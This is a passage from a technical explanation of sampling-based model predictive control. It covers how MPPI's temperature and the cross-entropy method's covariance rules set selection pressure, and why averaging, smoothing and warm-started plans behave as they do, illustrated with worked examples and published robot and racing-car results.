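With a fixed λ, the planner diverges from the base distribution as long as the reduction in expected cost exceeds λ times the added KL divergence. How far it diverges depends on the spread in trajectory costs, which changes with the state of the machine.

Suppose a car uses λ = 1. On an open straight, all steering plans are almost equally good, and five candidates cost 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The weights depend only on S/λ, so they match the row for λ = 10 above, and the divergence is 0.01 nats. Close to the edge of the track, the costs might be 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, which matches the row for λ = 0.1 and gives 1.61 nats. With the same λ, the selection pressure is 160 times as high near the edge as on the straight.

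The divergence grows with 1/λ at a rate of Var(S)/λ, where the variance is computed using the weights at that temperature. When λ is large compared with the spread of the costs, the weights stay nearly equal and the variance hardly changes, so integrating this rate from 1/λ = 0 gives a divergence of about Var(S)/(2λ²). The variance is at most a quarter of the squared cost range, so the divergence can never exceed (cost range)²/(8λ²). For the five costs, the variance under equal weights is 2 and the range is 4. At λ = 10, the approximation gives 0.01 nats, which is correct to two decimals. At λ = 1, it gives 1 nat, while the actual divergence is 0.61 nats and the upper limit is 2 nats.

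Changing the scorer usually also changes the effective temperature. Doubling all cost terms has the same effect on the weights as halving λ. If the cost is a sum over time steps, a longer horizon usually widens the spread of costs across samples, so a λ tuned for 50 steps will usually concentrate the weights on fewer samples at 100.

With a cap on the divergence, the planner minimizes the expected cost while keeping the divergence below a chosen number of nats, and λ takes whatever value satisfies that limit. The result differs most from that of a fixed λ when the scorer makes a large mistake. For example, if a model error gives the best of the five candidates a cost of −10 instead of 0, a fixed λ of 1 raises this candidate's weight from 0.64 to more than 0.999. With a cap of 0.61 nats, λ rises to about 5.4 and the weight reaches only 0.71, so the other candidates still contribute 29 percent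 of the plan. The cap limits how far a single wrong score can move the plan, although it doesn't detect the error.

### Rules that set λ at every step

After the rollouts, a planner can find the λ that gives a target divergence using only their costs. The divergence falls steadily as λ rises, so the planner can start with a λ that is too low and one that is too high, then repeatedly halve the interval between them. Each trial only recomputes the weights, which takes little time compared with simulating the candidates.

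The effective sample size is a common alternative target. *CoRAL* (2026), which uses a language model to write cost functions for robots that handle objects, selects λ at every planning iteration so that the effective sample size reaches a fixed share of the candidates. A fixed λ would be brittle because the language model also determines the scale of the cost. *CoRAL* also averages the cost over the horizon so that plans don't get a higher cost just for being longer.

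Setting a minimum effective sample size also limits the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights, which is at most ln(n/n_eff) for n candidates and an effective sample size of n_eff. If the effective sample size is at least a tenth of n, the divergence is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. With normally distributed costs and many candidates, an effective sample size of a tenth of n gives a divergence of half that limit, 1.15 nats. The temperature that gives an effective sample size of φn is then the standard deviation of the costs divided by √ln(1/φ), or 0.66 standard deviations for a tenth and 0.47 for a hundredth.

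This suggests setting λ to a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of the sampled costs, but that shortcut works badly with crash penalties. Suppose five plans cost 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, and the last one crashes. The standard deviation is about 399, and setting λ to that value gives the four safe plans nearly equal weights and the crashing plan 2 percent. Searching for the λ that gives an effective sample size of 2.1 yields about 1, which gives the safe plans clearly different weights and the crashing plan none.

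Setting λ to meet a target can make the planner select on very small cost differences. In a state where the choice of action matters little, the five costs might be 0, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004. To reach an effective sample size of 2.1, the planner has to lower λ to 0.0001, and the differences it then selects on may be simulation noise. The planner can avoid this by computing the λ that meets the divergence cap and using the larger of that value and a fixed λ. It then raises λ above the fixed value only when the divergence would otherwise exceed the cap. The fixed λ should correspond to a cost difference that matters on the real machine.

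Walker and colleagues also adapt λ at each step from the sampled costs, using a heuristic. Le, Tumu and Mangharam (2026), in *Toward Single-Step MPPI via Differentiable Predictive Control*, learn it. Their planner looks only one step ahead during operation, so to compensate they use the cost over a long horizon to train λ, the weights of the one-step cost, and a neural network that proposes actions. Training requires the derivative of each candidate's weight with respect to λ, which is that weight times the difference between the candidate's cost and the weighted average cost, divided by λ². Raising λ therefore shifts weight from candidates with below-average cost to those with above-average cost. Le and colleagues also have to fix the overall scale of the cost weights, because multiplying the cost and λ by the same number leaves the candidates' weights unchanged.

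All these rules control how strongly the planner selects, but only the true return can show how much selection is best.

### Why averaging can beat picking the best

The averaged plan usually has a less extreme score than the best candidate, but it often works better. The reason is clearest when a plan contains many numbers.

A plan with eight inputs over 20 steps has 160 values. In this example, the planner draws 256 candidates by adding independent random changes with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, and the cost falls linearly in one direction of the 160-dimensional space. Movement in that direction is useful, and movement in the other 159 is noise.

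| Rule | Useful movement | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 2.8 | 12.6 |
| Average of the best 26 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| MPPI with an effective sample size of 26 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| MPPI with λ equal to one standard deviation of the cost | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The best candidate scores highest because of one favorable component, but it also has random values in the other 159 directions, with a combined length of √159, or about 12.6. Averaging the selected candidates keeps the favorable component, which they all share, and partly cancels the noise. With 26 equally weighted candidates, the noise shrinks by a factor of √26. In MPPI, it shrinks by the square root of the effective sample size.

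The noise would be harmless if the cost were purely linear, but real costs also have curvature, because large random inputs throw the machine off course or waste energy. Suppose the cost, measured in standard deviations of its linear part, also rises by 0.02 for each unit of squared distance from the starting plan. Noise then adds 3.2 to the cost of a typical candidate. Even the best of 256 candidates is about 0.3 worse than the starting plan, while the plan made by averaging the best 26 is about 1.4 better. Here, a planner that executes its best candidate would do better to keep its old plan.

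Averaging cancels only errors that differ between candidates. If the model scores hard braking too highly, most high-scoring candidates will brake hard, and so will the averaged plan.

### Smoothing the plan

Some noise remains after averaging, and it makes the control command chatter, jumping up and down from one step to the next. Williams and colleagues remove it by fitting a low-order polynomial around each time step of the plan. The projection that produces the MPPI average minimizes a squared distance, so fitting the polynomials during the projection gives the same result as averaging first and smoothing afterward. Smoothing afterward is simpler because it only requires a Savitzky–Golay filter, which replaces each value with a fixed weighted sum of its neighbors.

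For a quadratic fit over five steps, the filter's weights are −3, 12, 17, 12 and −3, divided by 35. The filter leaves straight lines and parabolas unchanged and reduces independent noise by about 30 percent. In the example with 160 values, the noise would fall from 2.5 to about 1.7.

The filter also blurs intended jumps. If the plan applies no brake for several steps and then brakes fully, the filtered plan applies a quarter of the braking force one step early. Smoothing produces another plan that the planner has not simulated, and one more rollout can check it.

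### When good plans lie on both sides of an obstacle

The average of allowed inputs is normally allowed too. For example, if every candidate keeps the steering angle within its limits, so does their average. Lei and colleagues note that this holds for any convex set of inputs. But the average of several plans that avoid an obstacle can hit it, as Lee's example of the two safe paths showed.

Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization*, simulated a car that drives at constant speed through a cluttered area and can only steer. As it approached an obstacle, the good plans split into two groups, and standard MPPI averaged them and kept heading for the obstacle. The planner then had to reject many samples because they collided. Wang and colleagues instead sampled from a mixture of two normal distributions, each with its own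 center. With one update per control step, the planner rejected 56 percent of the samples from the single distribution and 51 percent from the mixture. With five updates, it rejected about 46 percent from each. These percentages measure wasted computation, not how well the car drove.

In another test, the obstacle grew while the car was approaching it. Standard MPPI, which uses a single distribution, had settled on passing on the right and had difficulty changing sides. The mixture also favored the right at first but kept some samples on the left, and it switched when the right side began to score worse.

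Lowering the temperature λ does not reliably keep the mean plan away from the obstacle. When both routes cost the same and the base distribution centers on the obstacle, Q* is symmetric at every λ, so its mean always points at the obstacle. With a finite number of candidates, a very low λ eventually gives most of the weight to a single plan, which breaks the tie by chance. The result then depends mostly on that plan and loses the benefit of averaging several hundred.

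The spread of the samples also matters if the planner moves the base distribution along with its plan. Suppose the only good plans have steering values very close to −1 or +1, equally good, and the planner samples around a value m with a standard deviation of σ. The ideal MPPI update then moves m to tanh(m/σ²). Starting from m = 0.1, slightly off center, a planner with σ = 2 moves to 0.025, back toward the obstacle. With σ = 0.5 it moves to 0.38, and further updates take it close to +1. The narrower distribution moves to one side because it produces many more good candidates there than on the other. Wide sampling is normally the safer choice, but here it produces good candidates on both sides almost equally often, so their average steers between the two routes.

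### What theory guarantees

Both 2026 papers on MPPI's convergence analyze repeated updates in which the base distribution moves with the plan. Fazlyab and colleagues interpret the update as gradient descent on the free energy −λ ln Z, treated as a function of the center of the sampling distribution. Rescaled by Σ/λ, the gradient is the center minus the mean of Q*, so a step of size one gives exactly the MPPI average. Averaging over the sampling noise makes the free energy smooth, so MPPI can follow its gradient even if the cost has jumps.

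Wang and colleagues reach the same update through expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to them. In MPPI, the first step reweights the candidates by exp(−S/λ), and the second fits a new normal distribution to the weighted candidates. Each exact update improves the free energy unless the gradient is already zero.

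The two analyses disagree about how large the sampling spread must be. Fazlyab and colleagues guarantee improvement if the sampling variance is at least D²/12, where D is the largest distance between two feasible plans, and they conclude that the spread must not be too small. For ten pushes limited to ±1 N, D is 6.3 N, so their rule requires a standard deviation of at least 1.8 N, almost twice the limit on each push. The EM proof guarantees improvement without this condition, so the rule is stricter than necessary. The improvement is in the free energy, which describes the whole cloud of candidates, so the plan at its center can still hit an obstacle.

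The EM analysis also shows how λ affects convergence speed. Near a solution, each update multiplies the remaining error by the ratio of the variance of Q* to the sampling variance. For the cart, each update leaves 81 percent of the error in the slowest-converging direction at λ = 2, 30 percent at λ = 0.2 and 4 percent at λ = 0.02. The plan converges to the exact optimum in all three cases, because the base distribution no longer pulls it toward zero push. A high temperature therefore only slows convergence here, whereas it left a permanent error in the earlier table.

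In a driving simulation, Fazlyab and colleagues measured an average cost of 26.1 with one update per step, 24.0 with five and 23.9 with ten, while the runtime rose from 17 to 34 and then 48 seconds. Log-MPPI, which uses a different sampling distribution, reached 24.3 in 17 seconds with one update. The averages cover only three random seeds. Both papers analyze exact averages, so their results leave out the error from using a finite number of samples. Neither proves anything about the closed loop with replanning.

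Whether the MPPI average is a good answer also depends on the problem. Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, distinguish three cases:

| Problem | Status of MPPI |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances, and the controller can react at every step | Exact if the input enters the dynamics linearly, the noise enters through the input, and the control cost matches λΣ⁻¹ |
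| Random disturbances, and the planner must fix one plan in advance | A heuristic approximation with an error of unknown size |
| No disturbances | Exact only in the limit, as λ and the sampling variance shrink together |

Most robot planners fall under the last case. They simulate without disturbances and add noise only to explore. Homburger and colleagues criticize users for tacitly ignoring the resulting error. They prove that, for smooth problems without constraints, halving the sampling standard deviation and dividing λ by four reduces the error in the plan about fourfold and the excess cost about sixteenfold, once the standard deviation and λ are small.

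Shrinking λ and the sampling variance by the same factor leaves the control-cost weight unchanged, because that weight is λ divided by the variance. For the cart, which has linear dynamics, the ideal plan therefore stays at 0.79 and −0.65 N, the optimum for a cost that includes control effort. Lowering only λ moves the plan toward 1 and −1 N because it reduces the penalty on effort. If a lower temperature improves driving, the reason may be that the control-cost weight was too high.

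Homburger and colleagues' algorithm runs several updates per step. Each update lowers the standard deviation and λ together and recenters the samples on the latest plan, with the correction for the base distribution. Recentering is necessary because narrower samples around zero push are less likely to contain good plans. For the cart, halving the standard deviation and quartering λ increases the divergence of Q* from the base distribution, from 2.2 to 3.7 nats.

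Lei and colleagues allow the cost to have several local minima, and the dynamics and cost can have kinks but not jumps. They also assume a single best plan, which excludes the two-sided obstacle. Their bound on the distance between the ideal MPPI plan and the best plan is a radius R, which can be chosen, plus a term for the weight on plans outside that radius. The second term is 2u√D/p times exp(−g/λ), where u is the input limit, D is now the number of values in a plan, p is the chance that one draw from the base distribution lands very near the best plan, and g is roughly the cost gap between plans near the best and plans outside the radius. For 20 values limited to ±1 and a chance of one in a million, λ has to be about g/18 or lower to bring this term below 0.1. If a better-placed base distribution raises the chance to one in a thousand, about g/11 is low enough. A planner that starts near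 a good plan can therefore use a higher temperature.

The error from finite sampling grows as λ falls. In the crudest version of Lei and colleagues' bound, it grows with exp(C²/(2λ²)), where C is the highest possible cost. Halving λ doubles the exponent that reduces the bias but quadruples the one that increases the sampling error. *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) describes the same conflict: removing the bias requires the temperature to go to zero, but the effective sample size collapses as it does. Its method uses feedback from an entropy measure to adapt the cooling instead of following a fixed schedule.

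## Repeating the search with the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples each new batch around the best candidates from the previous one, so the effects of selection accumulate over rounds. How much they accumulate depends less on the number of rounds than on how the planner updates the spread of its samples.

### The algorithm

Reuven Rubinstein introduced the cross-entropy method in 1999. It grew out of the study of rare events, such as a failure that occurs once in a million simulations. Ordinary simulation almost never produces such an event, so engineers simulate from a distribution that makes it common and then correct for the change. Rubinstein's method finds that distribution by repeatedly keeping the runs that came closest to the event, fitting a new distribution to them and simulating again. For optimization, the rare event is a cost below some threshold, and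 the threshold falls each round.

In a planner, one search runs as follows:

1. Start with a normal distribution for every number in the plan, usually with mean zero and a common standard deviation.
2. Draw n candidates, roll them out in the model and score them.
3. Keep the K candidates with the lowest cost, the elites.
4. Fit a new normal distribution to the elites, using their average as the mean and their spread as the covariance.
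5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. Execute the first action of the final mean, or of the best candidate found.

*Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri et al., 2020) describes a plain version of the method that starts again from zero at every control step and executes the first action of the mean plan. The paper's own variant, iCEM, returns the best plan it has found.

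The method's name comes from step 4, which chooses the normal distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution of the elites. This divergence equals the cross-entropy of the two distributions minus a term that doesn't depend on the normal distribution, so minimizing one minimizes the other.

MPPI performs the same refit with different weights, as Walker and colleagues point out. CEM weights all elites equally and gives the other candidates no weight. Because it uses only the ranking of the candidates, it needs no temperature, and doubling every cost does not change the result. Each round selects relative to the latest distribution, without MPPI's penalty for moving away from the base distribution, so the plan can drift from where the search began.

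### How far the pressure compounds

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) plan with a world model, a learned network that predicts future states in a compressed representation of camera images. For a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, they run 30 rounds, drawing 300 candidate plans and keeping the best 30 in each round. Keeping the best tenth gives log2 10, or 3.3 bits, of selection, so 30 rounds nominally give 100 bits. A plan at that level would turn up about once in 10^30 random draws from the starting distribution. The search uses 9,000 rollouts in total, while picking the best of 9,000 draws in a single round would give only 13 bits.

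The nominal count would be correct if each new batch came from exactly the part of the old distribution that the elites occupy, because the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, and so on. But CEM draws the new batch from a normal distribution fitted to the elites, which has a different shape.

Suppose the plan is a single push, the starting distribution has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 N, and harder pushes always score better. With a very large batch, the elites are all pushes above 1.28 N. Their mean is 1.755 N and their standard deviation is 0.41 N. In the next round, the mean again moves by 1.755 standard deviations, but the standard deviation is now only 0.41 N. The steps form a geometric series, so the mean can never exceed 1.755/(1 − 0.41), or about 3 N. Only one push in 700 from the starting distribution is that hard, which corresponds to 9.4 optimization bits.

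If the planner moves the mean but keeps the spread at 1 N, each round adds 1.755 N to the mean. After five rounds the mean is at 8.8 N, which corresponds to 60 bits.

Planners usually use a third rule. A plan contains many numbers, so they refit the spread of each one separately and ignore correlations between them (a diagonal covariance). Suppose the score depends equally on 20 numbers. The elites are then selected by the sum of those numbers, and each number varies almost as much among the elites as among all the samples. Each refit lowers a number's standard deviation by only 2 percent, so the mean keeps moving almost as fast as with a fixed spread.

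The table shows how far the mean is from its starting point, in standard deviations of the starting distribution's score, followed by the optimization bits.

| Rounds | Nominal bits | One number, spread refitted | Spread fixed | 20 numbers, spreads refitted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.8 (4.7 bits) | 1.8 (4.7 bits) | 1.8 (4.7 bits) |
| 2 | 6.6 | 2.5 (7.2 bits) | 3.5 (12 bits) | 3.5 (12 bits) |
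| 5 | 17 | 2.9 (9.3 bits) | 8.8 (60 bits) | 8.4 (55 bits) |
| 30 | 100 | 3.0 (9.4 bits) | 53 (2,000 bits) | 39 (1,100 bits) |

The same 30 rounds can amount to 9 bits or 2,000, depending on the covariance rule. None of the three cases matches the nominal 100 bits. With a full covariance matrix and a very large batch, the 20-number plan would behave like the single push, because the refit would narrow only the one direction that affects the score.

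These figures assume a score that keeps improving in one direction. A real cost has a minimum, and actuators have limits, so the plan stops changing once it reaches the best value in the model. The real system may stop improving earlier, and the planner can't detect this from its own scores. Refitting also removes any guarantee that depends on sampling from the top tenth of the original distribution, because later batches contain plans that this distribution would almost never produce.

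The final choice in step 6 matters more when the spread stays wide. Returning the best of 300 candidates instead of the mean adds another round of best-of-n selection. After five rounds on the single push, this extra selection gains 0.03 N if the planner refits the spread and 1.1 N if it keeps the spread fixed.

### Why the spread can collapse too early

The limit of 3 N is a problem when the best plan is beyond it. Suppose the best push is 5 N and the cost rises with the distance from it. Below 5 N, harder pushes score better, so the ranking is the same as before and CEM stops at about 3 N, however many rounds it runs. Keeping the spread fixed brings the mean close to 5 N after three rounds.

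Keeping more candidates, such as half of them, doesn't help. The spread shrinks more slowly, but each step is also shorter, and the total movement is only 2 N. Keeping the best 1 percent gives a total of 3.9 N. The starting spread therefore has to be wide enough for good plans to lie within about three standard deviations.

Small batches cause a different kind of collapse. If a planner computes the variance of 30 elites by dividing by 30, the estimate is usually a little too low, and the next round starts from this low value. Even if all candidates score the same, the standard deviation typically falls by 3.4 percent per round, reaching 36 percent of its starting value after 30 rounds. With five elites, it typically falls by 22 percent per round.

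A full covariance matrix makes this worse, because 30 elites vary in at most 29 directions. In a plan of 60 numbers, the other 31 directions would lose all their spread after one refit. Some planners compromise by choosing the correlations between time steps in advance and updating only the variance of each number.

### Keeping the spread open

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum standard deviation. If the planner in the one-push example keeps the standard deviation at or above 0.3 N, each later round moves the mean by another 0.53 N, and the mean reaches 6.7 N after ten rounds. Adding noise has a similar effect. If the planner adds 0.1 to the variance after every refit, the standard deviation settles at 0.35 N and the mean moves by 0.6 N per round. Both remedies let the search reach distant plans, but they also remove the limit that kept total selection pressure at 9.4 bits.

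*Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses a version of iCEM that smooths its updates. It sets the new mean to γ times the old mean plus (1 − γ) times the elites' average, and updates the standard deviation the same way. Smoothing protects the search from a single unlucky batch. But for the single push, it shortens each step and slows the narrowing by the same factor, so the mean still stops at 3 N for any γ below 1. Some planners smooth the variance instead of the standard deviation, which raises the limit to 3.7 N when γ = 0.5.

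iCEM also keeps good candidates from one round to the next. The version in *Bilinear World Models* (2026) puts the five best sequences of the previous round into the new batch, together with the current mean. With a deterministic model, the best score in the batch can then never get worse. Adding the mean also means that the planner simulates the average before it executes it, which catches the case where two good plans average into a bad one. Kept elites do not widen the distribution, however, and a plan that the model overrates stays in the batch as well.

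iCEM's other change concerns the noise itself. If a plan has 30 pushes and the planner draws each one independently with a standard deviation of 1 N, the average push has a standard deviation of only 0.18 N. Most candidates shake the machine without moving it far. Colored noise varies slowly over the horizon, so it produces more plans that push in one direction for some time. The planner takes independent noise, splits it into frequencies, multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by f^(−β/2) and rescales the result to the intended variance. *Bilinear World Models* uses β = 2, so doubling the frequency halves the amplitude. At β = 0, the noise is independent again.

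Colored noise changes the base distribution before any selection. A long, steady push may be extremely rare among independent draws but common among correlated ones, so selecting it takes far fewer bits when the noise is colored.

### Limiting the change between rounds

A trust region limits how far the sampling distribution may move in one round. In *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions*, Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026) choose the new distribution with the lowest expected cost under two constraints. Its KL divergence from the previous distribution must not exceed ε nats, and its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, must not fall below a floor. The new density is proportional to the old density raised to the power η/(η + α), times exp(−S/(η + α)). Here η and α are the Lagrange multipliers for the KL limit and the entropy floor, and the planner computes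 both from the sampled costs.

If the entropy floor has no effect, α is zero and the weights are MPPI's, with η as the temperature. The method then applies the cap on KL from the previous section in every round. If the floor has an effect, the exponent on the old density is below one, which flattens the distribution. Finally, the planner replaces the result with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variances. The planner searches over only two numbers, η and α, no matter how long the plan is.

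In a test on swinging up a pole on a cart, with 100 samples and five rounds, the best limit was ε = 2. A larger limit made the updates too aggressive, and a smaller one needed more rounds. Two nats is a strong selection, because an update that reaches the limit has an effective sample size of at most 14 of the 100 candidates.

In the one-push example, CEM's refit on the best tenth also diverges from the previous distribution by 2 nats, but part of that divergence comes from narrowing the spread. When the score is linear, the trust-region update leaves the spread unchanged and moves the mean by two standard deviations. After five rounds of this update, the mean is at 10 N and the KL divergence from the starting distribution is 50 nats, although the five 2-nat limits add up to only 10. Limiting the divergence between rounds makes each update more reliable, but limiting the total would require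 a limit relative to the starting distribution.

In simulation, the trust-region planners reached lower costs than planners with a rule-of-thumb temperature in most comparisons with 100 samples or fewer. When backing up a truck with a trailer, they did better after three rounds than the others did after ten. They also beat a CEM planner that used the same evenly spread samples. The extra optimization raised computing time per control step from 171 to 202 milliseconds on the pole task. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since Walker and colleagues chose ε by a sweep on the pole task but used settings from earlier work for the comparison planners.

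The entropy floor made little difference in these comparisons. It did help in a constructed case with a plan of two numbers, a starting distribution far from the best plan and 100 rounds. There, the floor kept the distribution from collapsing before it reached the optimum.

### Racing CEM against MPPI

Williams and colleagues ran the most extensive test of CEM against MPPI on a real machine in 2017. They tested each method on their one-fifth-scale car with three speed targets, two driving directions and two learned models of the car, for a total of 24 settings, and planned 100 laps for each setting. They completed 17 settings, more than 1,700 laps in all, and abandoned the other seven because the car drove too recklessly or unstably.

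The CEM controller averaged the best 20 percent of the candidates with equal weights. Both controllers used the same cost function and planned two seconds ahead. Williams and colleagues kept CEM's covariance fixed. In their experience, it otherwise shrinks rapidly once the search finds a good trajectory, and a good plan can become catastrophic within a few time steps because the surroundings keep changing. They tried several simple ways to widen the covariance again, but none worked well in general.

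These are the results with the better of the two models, a neural network:

| Speed target (m/s) | Direction | MPPI: successful laps | CEM: successful laps | MPPI: lap time (s) | CEM: lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | counter-clockwise | 100% | 100% | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| 6 | clockwise | 100% | 100% | 16.0 | 12.6 |
| 8.5 | counter-clockwise | 100% | 91% | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| 8.5 | clockwise | 100% | 85% | 12.2 | 10.8 |
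| 11 | counter-clockwise | 100% | 66% | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| 11 | clockwise | 76% | below 50% | 10.1 | – |

CEM drove faster than MPPI at every target speed for which it has a lap time, but it left the track more often. With the other model, a weighted sum of functions taken mostly from vehicle physics, CEM completed fewer than half of the laps at 8.5 m/s, while MPPI completed 89 percent.

Williams and colleagues attribute the failures to the equal weights. If 90 of 100 candidates leave the track, the best 20 include ten that leave it, and CEM gives them the same weight as the ten that stay on. MPPI can reduce their weight to almost zero because the cost function adds a large penalty for leaving the track. The counter-clockwise runs support this explanation, because CEM also crossed the boundary there even though the neural model predicted the car's motion accurately. With the same model, MPPI failed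 only when the car drove clockwise at the highest speed, where the model predicted sharper turns than the car made.

The speed difference complicates the comparison, because it is easier to keep a slower car on the track. MPPI still did better counter-clockwise, where it completed every lap at an average of 9.3 seconds, while CEM failed on 9 percent of laps at 10.7 seconds. MPPI's advantage is much less clear clockwise. At lap times between 10 and 11 seconds, MPPI succeeded on 76 percent of laps and CEM on 85 percent, though CEM was slower.

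The experiment also provides little evidence about repeated search, because this CEM controller made only one update per control step. Since its covariance was also fixed, the two controllers differed only in their weights. Williams and colleagues report a single elite fraction, and a smaller one might have kept more off-track plans out of the average.

### What later comparisons found

Later experiments, all in simulation, have mostly tested the number of rounds. In *Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral Strategies* (Asmar, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022), the planner refits its sampling distribution with CEM for several rounds, then computes the plan from the last batch with MPPI's exponential weights. Plans that leave the track can still influence where the planner samples, but they get almost no weight in the plan it executes.

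They compared the combined planner with ordinary MPPI, giving both the same total number of rollouts per control step. With one planner steering four cars around a track together, the combined planner completed every trial with 750 rollouts, while MPPI completed 67 percent. MPPI reached 96 percent with 2,250 rollouts. With five cars, MPPI finished only 3 of 25 trials even with 6,000 rollouts, while the combined planner controlled up to six cars with 1,500.

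The combined version also did much better than MPPI on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six inputs. It earned a higher reward with 500 rollouts (2,771) than MPPI did with 3,000 (2,440). Its advantage was smaller on Ant, a walking robot with eight inputs. Asmar and colleagues did not tune either planner for these two tasks.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from refitting the covariance. With one car, every adaptive version outperformed MPPI except the one that moved only the mean. With four cars and 750 rollouts, however, that version completed 96 percent of the trials. With fewer samples, the choice of covariance estimator mattered more, and estimators designed to fit large matrices from few samples did best.

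The difference between CEM and exponential weighting is small when both run three rounds. In their study of deterministic samples, Walker and colleagues found that CEM usually gave slightly lower costs, while exponential weighting gave smoother control signals. Their tasks had quadratic costs without a hard penalty, so CEM's equal weighting of its elites did less harm than on the dirt track.

### Published settings

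The settings in published planners vary widely:

| Planner | Task | Candidates per round | Selection | Rounds | Horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, CEM (2017) | Racing a small car | not stated | best 20%, equal weights | 1 | 80 |
| Maes and colleagues (2026) | Pushing a T-shaped block | 300 | best 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Maes and colleagues (2026) | Reaching with an arm, moving a cube, changing rooms | 300 | best 30 | 10 | 25 |
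| Walker and colleagues, deterministic samples (2026) | Swinging up a pole | 20–300 | exponential weights | 3 | 30 |
| Walker and colleagues, deterministic samples (2026) | Backing up a truck | 20–300 | exponential weights | 3 | 15 |
| Walker and colleagues, trust regions (2026) | Two running robots | 100 | exponential weights, KL limit of 3 nats | 3 | 10 |

The number of rounds depends partly on how often the planner has to choose a new command or plan. The racing car needs a new command every 25 milliseconds, which leaves time for one round if the batch is large. Maes and colleagues execute all 25 steps of a plan before they search again, and a search takes just under a second. But the machine then runs for 25 steps without correction, during which errors in the model can build up.

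Anyone who copies such settings should also copy the covariance rule, the starting spread and the noise. Thirty rounds with a refitted spread apply a very different amount of selection from thirty with a floor on the spread. The batch size should suit the hardware. Walker and colleagues note that if a processor handles 32 rollouts at a time, a 33rd roughly doubles the computing time.

Tracking the standard deviation of the samples and the distance of the mean from its starting point after every round, both in units of the starting standard deviation, helps set the number of rounds. If the standard deviation drops to a few percent after three rounds while the plan still changes from one random seed to the next, the search has collapsed. More rounds will not help, but a wider start, more elites or a floor on the standard deviation might. If the mean is still moving at a steady rate in the last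 round, selection pressure is growing with every round. Comparing the true return for 1, 3, 10 and 30 rounds then shows where to stop.

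## Starting each search from the previous plan

CEM repeats its search several times before the machine moves. Most planners also start each search from the result of the previous control step, so the search continues while the machine runs. Williams and colleagues consider this reuse key to their controller's performance. Reuse lets a planner that runs only one round per step find plans that no single batch would contain.

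### Shifting the plan

After each search, the planner sends the first action to the motors, moves every other action one slot forward and fills the empty last slot. The next search draws its candidates around this shifted plan. Williams and colleagues fill the last slot with zero steering and zero throttle. *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control* (Wagener, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) either repeats the last action or inserts a default. The shift works because two consecutive searches share all their actions except the first of the earlier search and the last of the later one, as *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control* (2022) points out.

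Suppose the planner's best plan for the cart is to push 1 N forward and then 1 N back. After the first push, the shifted plan is −1 N and then 0 N. If the cart weighs 1 kg, as in the model, it is now at 0.5 m and moving at 1 m/s, and the shifted plan is already the best one. If the cart is loaded and weighs 1.25 kg, it is at 0.4 m and moving at 0.8 m/s, and the best plan in the model is −0.6 N and then −0.2 N. The shifted plan is still a much better starting point than not pushing at all, with a predicted cost of 0.29 compared with 1.64.

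The racing car of Williams and colleagues plans two seconds ahead at 40 steps per second, so its plan holds 80 actions per control input. Each action enters at the end of the plan and moves one slot forward at each step, so the planner revises it 80 times before executing it. With a thousand candidates per step, 80,000 rollouts contribute to each steering command. Each revision starts from a newer measured state, unlike CEM's rounds within one step, which all start from the same one. The early revisions contribute less, because an action two seconds away affects only the end of the rollout, where the model's prediction is usually worst.

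### How the base distribution drifts

For two normal distributions with the same covariance Σ, the KL divergence between plans centered on U and Ũ is

½ · Σₜ (uₜ − ũₜ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (uₜ − ũₜ),

where the sum runs over the time steps. This extends the formula for the cart's single push to a whole plan. Suppose each search moves one planned action by 0.1 standard deviations, always in the same direction. Each move has a divergence of 0.005 nats. After 80 steps the action is eight standard deviations from where it began, a divergence of 32 nats, although the 80 separate divergences add up to only 0.4. If the moves went back and forth at random, the total would also average 0.4 nats. Steady moves in one direction therefore make the divergence grow with the square of the number of steps, and a log of the selection pressure at each step would not show it.

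The car's steering noise has a variance of 0.0306, so its standard deviation is 0.175. A steering command of 0.7 is four standard deviations, or 8 nats, from zero, and holding it for half a second (20 steps) puts the plan 160 nats from zero steering. A planner would practically never draw such a plan from noise around zero. If it instead starts each search from its previous plan and moves that plan by a fifth of a standard deviation per step, it gets there in half a second.

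In MPPI, the parameter α, which sets how closely the base distribution follows the current plan, limits the drift. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, repeated updates settle on the plan that minimizes S plus λ(1 − α) times its KL divergence from zero control. Each nat of divergence therefore adds λ to the objective within one search, but only λ(1 − α) over many. Williams and colleagues set these two weights to 12.5 and 0.1, which makes α 0.992. For the cart with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, repeated searches from the starting state settle at pushes of 0.97 and −0.95 N. With the base fixed at zero push, MPPI reaches that plan only at λ = 0.02.

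The same pull also shrinks leftover actions that no longer affect the cost. At α = 0.992, they shrink by 0.8 percent per step, so after 80 steps they are about half their original size.

This drift matters if the model is wrong, because an error that slightly favors harder steering in every search moves the plan just as a real advantage would. Tracking the total selection pressure requires logging the divergence from a fixed reference, such as zero control, as well as from the previous plan.

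### The shift as online learning

Wagener and colleagues interpret the shifted search through the theory of online learning, in which a learner makes a decision in each round, finds out how good it was and adjusts. For a planner, the decision is the shifted plan. The machine's next state then determines how well each plan would perform from there.

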